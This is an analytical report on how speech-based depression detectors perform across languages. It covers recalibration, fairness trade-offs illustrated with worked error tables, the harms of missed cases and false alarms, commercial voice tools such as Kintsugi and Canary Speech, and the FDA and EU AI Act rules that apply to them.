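Recalibration keeps the foreign detector and changes only the score at which it flags someone. It takes little work and can fix a detector that ranks people well but flags nearly everyone or almost no one. It might help the mixed-language recurrent network of Pattanayak and colleagues, which ranked the Mandarin test speakers fairly well but missed most of the depressed ones.

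Recalibration can't change the ranking of scores, so the AUC limits what it can achieve. If scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the cut-off where sensitivity equals specificity gives these results.

| Detector and test speakers | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity at best |
|---|---|---|
| Italian voice-and-word detector on English speakers | 0.52 | 51% |
| Emotion-trained detector on Danish speakers | 0.71 | 65% |
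| Italian voice detector on Mandarin speakers (CMDC) | 0.77 | 70% |
| Chinese detector on new Chinese women | 0.90 | 82% |

Even a detector that reached the 70% in the third row would be hard to use for screening. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, it would find 70 of the 100 and wrongly flag 270 others.

Finding the new cut-off also takes local recordings. Suppose a clinic records 50 healthy local people and sets the cut-off so that the detector flags five of them, aiming for a specificity of 90%. The true specificity could be from about 81% to 97%. The clinic would also need recordings of depressed people to estimate how many the detector will miss at that cut-off. If the local diagnoses are biased, a cut-off tuned to match them will be biased too.

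### Comparing people with themselves

Another way to handle differences between languages is to track changes in each person's speech over time. Vietnamese and Spanish speakers have very different normal speaking rates, but a drop of 0.3 syllables a second from either baseline can mean the same thing. Subtracting a person's baseline also removes the effects of accent, sex and vocal anatomy, and of the microphone if the person keeps using the same one.

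Speech varies from day to day, which makes a change in one person hard to detect. If the standard deviation of a person's speech rate is 0.3 syllables a second across recordings, the standard deviation of the difference between two recordings is 0.42, which would hide a drop of 0.3. Averaging eight recordings from before the drop and eight from after reduces this to 0.15, half the size of the drop. A phone app could collect that many recordings, but a clinic that sees a patient twice could not.

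The Danish remission result suggests that some changes are large enough to detect. The smartphone study by Cummins and colleagues is less encouraging, because the links it found between speech and symptoms were too weak to reveal much about one person. Personal baselines also do not help someone who is already ill when first recorded, so they suit monitoring for relapse better than screening.

### Ranking the remedies

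The order below reflects the strength of the evidence that each remedy helps in a new language.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training on local patients | Good results in several languages | Accuracy at different numbers of speakers |
| Moving the cut-off | Follows from the arithmetic when the AUC is good | Cut-off set on some local speakers and tested on others |
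| Training on emotion | AUC of 0.71 on Danish speakers | The same model outside the Germanic languages |
| Multilingual encoders with fine-tuning | F1 up from 0.83 to 0.91 on Chinese | English-only detector, and a monolingual encoder on the same speakers |
| Personal baselines | 25 Danish patients in remission | Patients who stayed ill, in more than one language |
| Contrastive alignment | F1 up from 0.622 to 0.640 on Mandarin | Proof that it beats a linear classifier |
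| Adversarial training | About three more Italians classified correctly | Any test that isolates its effect on a new language |
| Covariance alignment | 81.1% on Chinese, with samples split at random | Any test with speakers kept apart |

One experiment could fill most of the last column. Researchers would set aside at least 60 depressed and 60 healthy speakers of the new language for testing, then train on 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 other local speakers. At each size, they would compare a linear classifier trained only on the local speakers with the same classifier trained on English data as well, and with each alignment method. A method would be worth using if it reached the same accuracy with clearly fewer local patients. The Chinese data that Di and colleagues used are large enough for this, although they include only women.

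## Who is harmed by the errors, and what do the rules require?

Missed cases and false alarms harm different people, and which error matters more depends on how an organisation uses the detector. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 speakers of another language, and 100 people in each group are depressed. The detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in English, but 30% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the other language, the same kind of imbalance as in the English-to-Mandarin tests.

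| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Depressed and missed | 20 | 70 |
| Healthy and flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy and cleared | 720 | 855 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 31% | 40% |
| Share of all decisions that are right (accuracy) | 80% | 88.5% |
| Share of cleared people who are depressed | 2.7% | 7.6% |

The detector misses 50 more depressed people in the other language, yet its precision and accuracy are both higher there. If a company reported only those two figures, its tool would appear to work better in the language where it misses more depressed people.

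Fairness can be defined in several ways. Equal sensitivity means that the detector finds the same share of depressed people in each group, and this one does not. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right in each group, but here flags are slightly less likely to be right for English speakers. Calibration means that the detector's probabilities are accurate in each group, so that about 30% of people given a 30% chance of depression are depressed. If the clinic tells everyone it clears that their chance of depression is below 3%, that is true for the English speakers but not for the others.

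Calibration alone is weak protection. If 10% of speakers of the other language are depressed, a detector that can learn nothing from their voices could give each of them a 10% chance of depression. It would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify any of the depressed speakers.

The clinic could lower the cut-off for the other language, but it could not make both sensitivity and precision equal. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, finding 80 of the 100 depressed speakers would mean flagging about 350 healthy ones, and precision would fall to 19%. The criteria conflict even when a detector works equally well in both languages, if depression is more common in one of them:

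precision = s × π / (s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π))

If a screening tool has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, its precision (the share of flagged people who are depressed) is 31% in a group where a tenth of people are depressed and 50% in a group where a fifth are. To lower the second group's precision to 31% without changing sensitivity, a clinic would have to flag 45% of the healthy people in that group, up from 20%. No clinic should do that, so it has to choose between equal precision and equal error rates across groups.

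Real tools show the same pattern within English. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, by Mazur and colleagues, reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 72% for people under 60, compared with 63% and 87% for older people. If a tenth of each age group were depressed, 22% of the younger people flagged would be depressed, compared with 35% of the older people flagged, although the tool would miss a larger share of depressed people in the older group. The paper reports a precision of 69%, but over 45% of its participants scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. At the 8.6% rate of depressive episodes it gives for the United States, precision would be about 20%.

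### What the errors could cost

There seems to be no documented case of anyone being harmed because a speech detector misjudged their language. Researchers have documented unequal error rates, but the consequences described here are mostly predictions. The lack of cases is not very reassuring, because a depressed person whom a tool wrongly clears will usually not learn of the mistake.

In a clinic, the main concern is the 70 people the detector misses. They would be worse off if the clinic replaced a questionnaire with the tool, or if a doctor who suspected depression was reassured by the result. If the clinic used the tool only to pick out extra patients to talk to, the 70 would be no worse off.

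Karlin and colleagues tested a detector on an American health plan's calls. They list calls in other languages, mostly with an interpreter, as errors in the data, along with voicemails and calls with children, and expect call software or case managers to exclude such calls in routine use. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong scores, but if the insurer relied on the tool to decide whom to offer support, members who need an interpreter would get fewer offers.

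The study also treats large disagreements between the detector and the questionnaire as possible signs that a member understated or overstated their symptoms. Karlin and colleagues suggest that overstatement may reflect exaggeration or an attempt to get help. Therapists who listened to 42 of these calls agreed with the detector twice as often as with the questionnaire, which gives the idea some support. But when the detector handles a member's accent badly, the disagreement may come from the detector's error, and the insurer could doubt an honest answer.

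False flags do the most damage in hiring, because an applicant could lose a job without getting any treatment. In the example, English speakers are now worse off, because the detector flags 20% of healthy English speakers and only 5% of healthy speakers of the other language. Another detector could do the opposite. The Italian one described earlier seems to have flagged all 275 English speakers it was given.

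Immigration officers and police deal, often through interpreters, with many people whose languages no developer has tested and who are badly placed to challenge a detector's score. An officer might also mistake a flat or halting voice for evasiveness. There seems to be no documented use of depression detectors in either setting, so these harms too are predictions.

Errors could also distort the counts that health authorities use to share out money. In the example, the detector flags 260 English speakers and 75 speakers of the other language. An authority that divided counsellors according to flags would give the English speakers 78% of them, although both groups have the same amount of depression. There is a standard correction for a test's errors:

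true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

For the English speakers, the formula gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%, which is correct. Applying the English error rates to the other language gives (0.075 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about −21%, which is impossible. With that language's own error rates, the formula gives 10% again, so an authority needs to know how the detector performs in each language even if it only wants totals.

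### The tools on sale

American companies sell voice-based tools to clinics, telehealth services and insurers, usually without evidence that the tools work in languages other than English. Canary Speech (2026) describes software that screens adults for major depression and generalised anxiety. A clinician records at least 40 seconds of a patient's conversation and gets a result 10 to 15 seconds later. The company says the software is in use in the United States and available for pilots in "select international markets". It specifies the audio quality required, but not the languages in which it has tested the software.

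Even so, Canary Speech is expanding. In a June press release, the company announced that its tool for live consultations was available through Zoom's app marketplace (Canary Speech, 2026). Its chief executive expects such tools to move into hospital wards, according to *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch* (O'Connell, 2026).

Sonde Health's phone app takes 30-second voice recordings and gives the user a "mental fitness" score. *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers*, a study of psychiatric patients, describes the features behind the score, which include speech rate, pause duration and pitch variability. Using a single scale for speakers of all languages would therefore be risky, even if the app worked well in English.

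Developers outside the United States have tested some tools on speakers of other languages. *Depressive Mood Assessment Method Based on Emotion Level Derived from Voice* describes vitality, a measure that a Japanese team built and also tested on Romanian and Russian speakers. People with high scores on a depression questionnaire had a significantly different average vitality from people with low scores, but a difference in averages does not show that the same cut-off would work in all three languages. In Taiwan, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared an app's readings of 349 hospital nurses with standard psychological questionnaires (*Reliability, validity, and correlates of an AI voice emotion recognition app*).

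Pilots of commercial tools in low- and middle-income countries are harder to find than sales in rich countries, even though companies and researchers often cite the shortage of clinicians in poorer countries as a reason to build the tools.

### What happened to Kintsugi

Kintsugi, which made the tool that Mazur and colleagues tested, has closed its commercial business. Its founder, Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company would release its research and models to the public after spending $30 million. Anyone can now download the detector, but no company sells it or takes responsibility for its results.

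In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a presentation published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Chang described the product as "language-agnostic" and "invisible to the patient". The first claim conflicts with the developers' description of the released model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, which limits it to recordings of one person speaking English and warns of possible bias related to language and accent. The instructions for running the model include no step to check which language the person is speaking.

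The model is also designed for English. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, built it on an English-only version of Whisper and trained it on about 65,000 recordings of people across the United States speaking English. To protect patients' privacy, the software doesn't produce a transcript. But the team trained part of the network to reproduce, from sound alone, the numbers that the language model BERT computes from an English transcript. That part has learned something about English words, and there is no reason to expect it to work on Spanish or Vietnamese ones.

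Abramenko and colleagues also measured how much the words matter. They cloned the voices in 590 test recordings and had the synthetic voices read a passage from *Frankenstein*, so that depressed and healthy speakers said the same thing. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and to 0.67 with a passage from *1984*. The voice clearly carries some information without the words. The drop could come from losing the words or from the synthetic voices, which may not sound like ordinary speech.

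On its own test speakers, the model had a sensitivity and specificity of about 71%. It also gives separate scores for depression and anxiety, but these had a correlation of 0.999 across the test speakers, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire scores. The model in effect produces a single score, so a clinic could not use it to tell which of the two conditions a patient has.

### Independent tests

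Outside researchers have tested few of these products, and the results are worse than the companies' own. The insurer Cigna offered the public a free online tool, the StressWaves Test, advertised as a "clinical grade" measure of stress from speech. *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress* (Yawer, Liss and Berisha, 2023) found that the same person could get quite different results when tested again, and that the scores agreed poorly with established measures of stress. Although the tool was for stress rather than depression, the case shows that a large insurer can offer the public a voice tool before anyone outside has checked it.

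In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) ran Kintsugi's released model, unchanged, on three sets of American recordings.

| Test | People | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ interviews, judged by the PHQ-8 | 189 | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.79) |
| E-DAIC interviews, judged by the PHQ-8 | 219 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.79) |
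| Pregnant women, judged by the PHQ-8 | 136 | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.61) |
| The same women, judged by a postnatal depression scale | 136 | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.74) |

The model did no better than chance on the pregnant women when Wiley and colleagues judged it against the PHQ-8, and somewhat better when they judged it against a postnatal scale on the same recordings. They suggest that the PHQ-8's questions about sleep, appetite and tiredness pick up ordinary effects of pregnancy, while the model responds more to distress. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because they had not planned the comparison in advance and had changed the wording of the postnatal scale's answers. Still, performance dropped without any change of language, so a company that checked its tool only on the general American population could not promise that it works for pregnant English speakers, let alone pregnant Spanish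 speakers.

### The rules in the United States

The FDA treats software that claims to detect depression as a medical device, and a device with no approved predecessor usually has to go through the De Novo process. No speech-based depression detector seems to have completed it. Kintsugi met the agency four times between 2022 and 2025. The meeting topics listed in Chang's slides include the diagnosis to compare the tool with, the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and whether the tool was useful in practice, but not language.

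Kintsugi's trials were limited to English speakers. The pilot enrolled 132 Californians (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*). The main trial planned to compare the tool with structured clinical interviews in up to 1,000 adults (Decentrialz, *Study Evaluating the Kintsugi Voice Device for Detecting Moderate to Severe Depression*). Even a successful application would therefore have given no evidence of how well the tool works in other languages.

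One of Chang's slides gives a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, which was probably the target. The published tool would have missed it, since the 95% intervals reported by Mazur and colleagues start at 69% and 71.5%. However, they tested the tool against a questionnaire instead of an interview.

It is not entirely clear how far Kintsugi's application got. Chang's slides refer to the company's "FDA De Novo submission", but Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) reports that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never managed to file. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, argues that the process costs too much. It also points out that companies can avoid review by calling a product a wellness tool, presenting it as support for a clinician's decision, or adding a disclaimer that it isn't for diagnosis.

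Canary Speech takes the decision-support approach. Under "Regulatory Approval", it lists compliance with privacy and security standards, not FDA clearance. Those standards protect patients' recordings, but they don't test whether the software can recognise depression in any language.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of these tools since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, "except where the use is intended for medical or safety reasons" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), so software for detecting burnout or depression among employees or students remains illegal. A European hospital that routinely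 ran an app like the Taiwanese one on its nurses would probably break the rule.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the ban is limited to those two settings, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. It would not by itself stop an insurer from analysing its customers' calls or a clinic from screening its patients. Calling a tool a wellness product can take it out of FDA review in the United States, but in a European workplace it removes the medical exception to the ban.

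Article 10 of the Act requires developers of legal but high-risk detectors to use training and test data that suit the people the system is meant for. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. Software for diagnosing patients will often count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

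A company that trained only on American English would find it hard to argue that its data suit a clinic in Seville. But the Act sets no minimum sensitivity for each language and does not specify whether sensitivity or precision should be equal across languages. A developer could include a few dozen Spanish speakers and claim to have met the requirement. Whether that is enough will depend on technical standards and the bodies that approve devices.

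An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European medical device law still applies to clinical tools, but the AI Act's requirement about the setting does not.

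### Is an imperfect tool better than none?

Supporters of voice screening argue that the alternative is often no screening. Chang points out that American doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits. Le and colleagues report that more than 75% of people with depression in low- and middle-income countries go untreated, because of stigma and a shortage of professionals. A tool that works from ordinary conversation could reach people who would never fill in a questionnaire.

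The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much better than chance the tool is in the patient's language. The table applies several methods to 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. Each voice tool's cut-off is assumed to give equal sensitivity and specificity. The questionnaire row uses the pooled PHQ-9 sensitivity and specificity cited by Wiley and colleagues, both 85%.

| Method | Depressed people found | Healthy people flagged | Depressed people per 100 follow-up appointments |
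|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at chance in the patient's language | 50 | 450 | 10 |
| Kintsugi's model on outside interviews | 65 | 315 | 17 |
| Kintsugi's model on its own test speakers | 71 | 261 | 21 |
| PHQ-9 questionnaire | 85 | 135 | 39 |

The gap between the voice and PHQ-9 results is approximate, because the voice results come from comparisons with a questionnaire and the PHQ-9 results from comparisons with a clinical interview. The last column matters most where clinicians are scarce. A clinic with 100 appointments would see 10 depressed people if it picked patients at random or used a detector that performed at chance. In English, Kintsugi's model would raise that to about 20, which could justify using it where nothing else is available. With the PHQ-9, the clinic would see nearly 40.

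Chang estimates that a tool would increase "usable screening" 15-fold even if it gave no answer for 35% of patients. That figure compares the 65% of patients who would get an answer with the 4% who get screened now. It doesn't account for accuracy, so a tool that gave random answers to 65% of patients would achieve the same increase.

The questionnaire also takes time and work. Case managers in the study by Karlin and colleagues spent nearly 20% of their call time on it, and it needs a good translation and someone to read it to people who can't read. Voice analysis could be cheaper once it works in a language. But where most patients go untreated because there are too few professionals, finding more patients will do little unless someone can treat them.

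To support the argument, researchers would need to test the tool where supporters want to use it, in the local language. They could randomly assign clinics to usual care, a questionnaire read aloud by a health worker, or the voice tool. Interviewers who don't know the results would then check who was depressed, including a sample of people the tool had judged not depressed. The researchers would also count how many depressed people got treatment and recovered, and how much time clinicians spent on people who were well. Clinics would still have a reason to use a voice tool that beat usual care but not the questionnaire if it cost much less per recovered patient.
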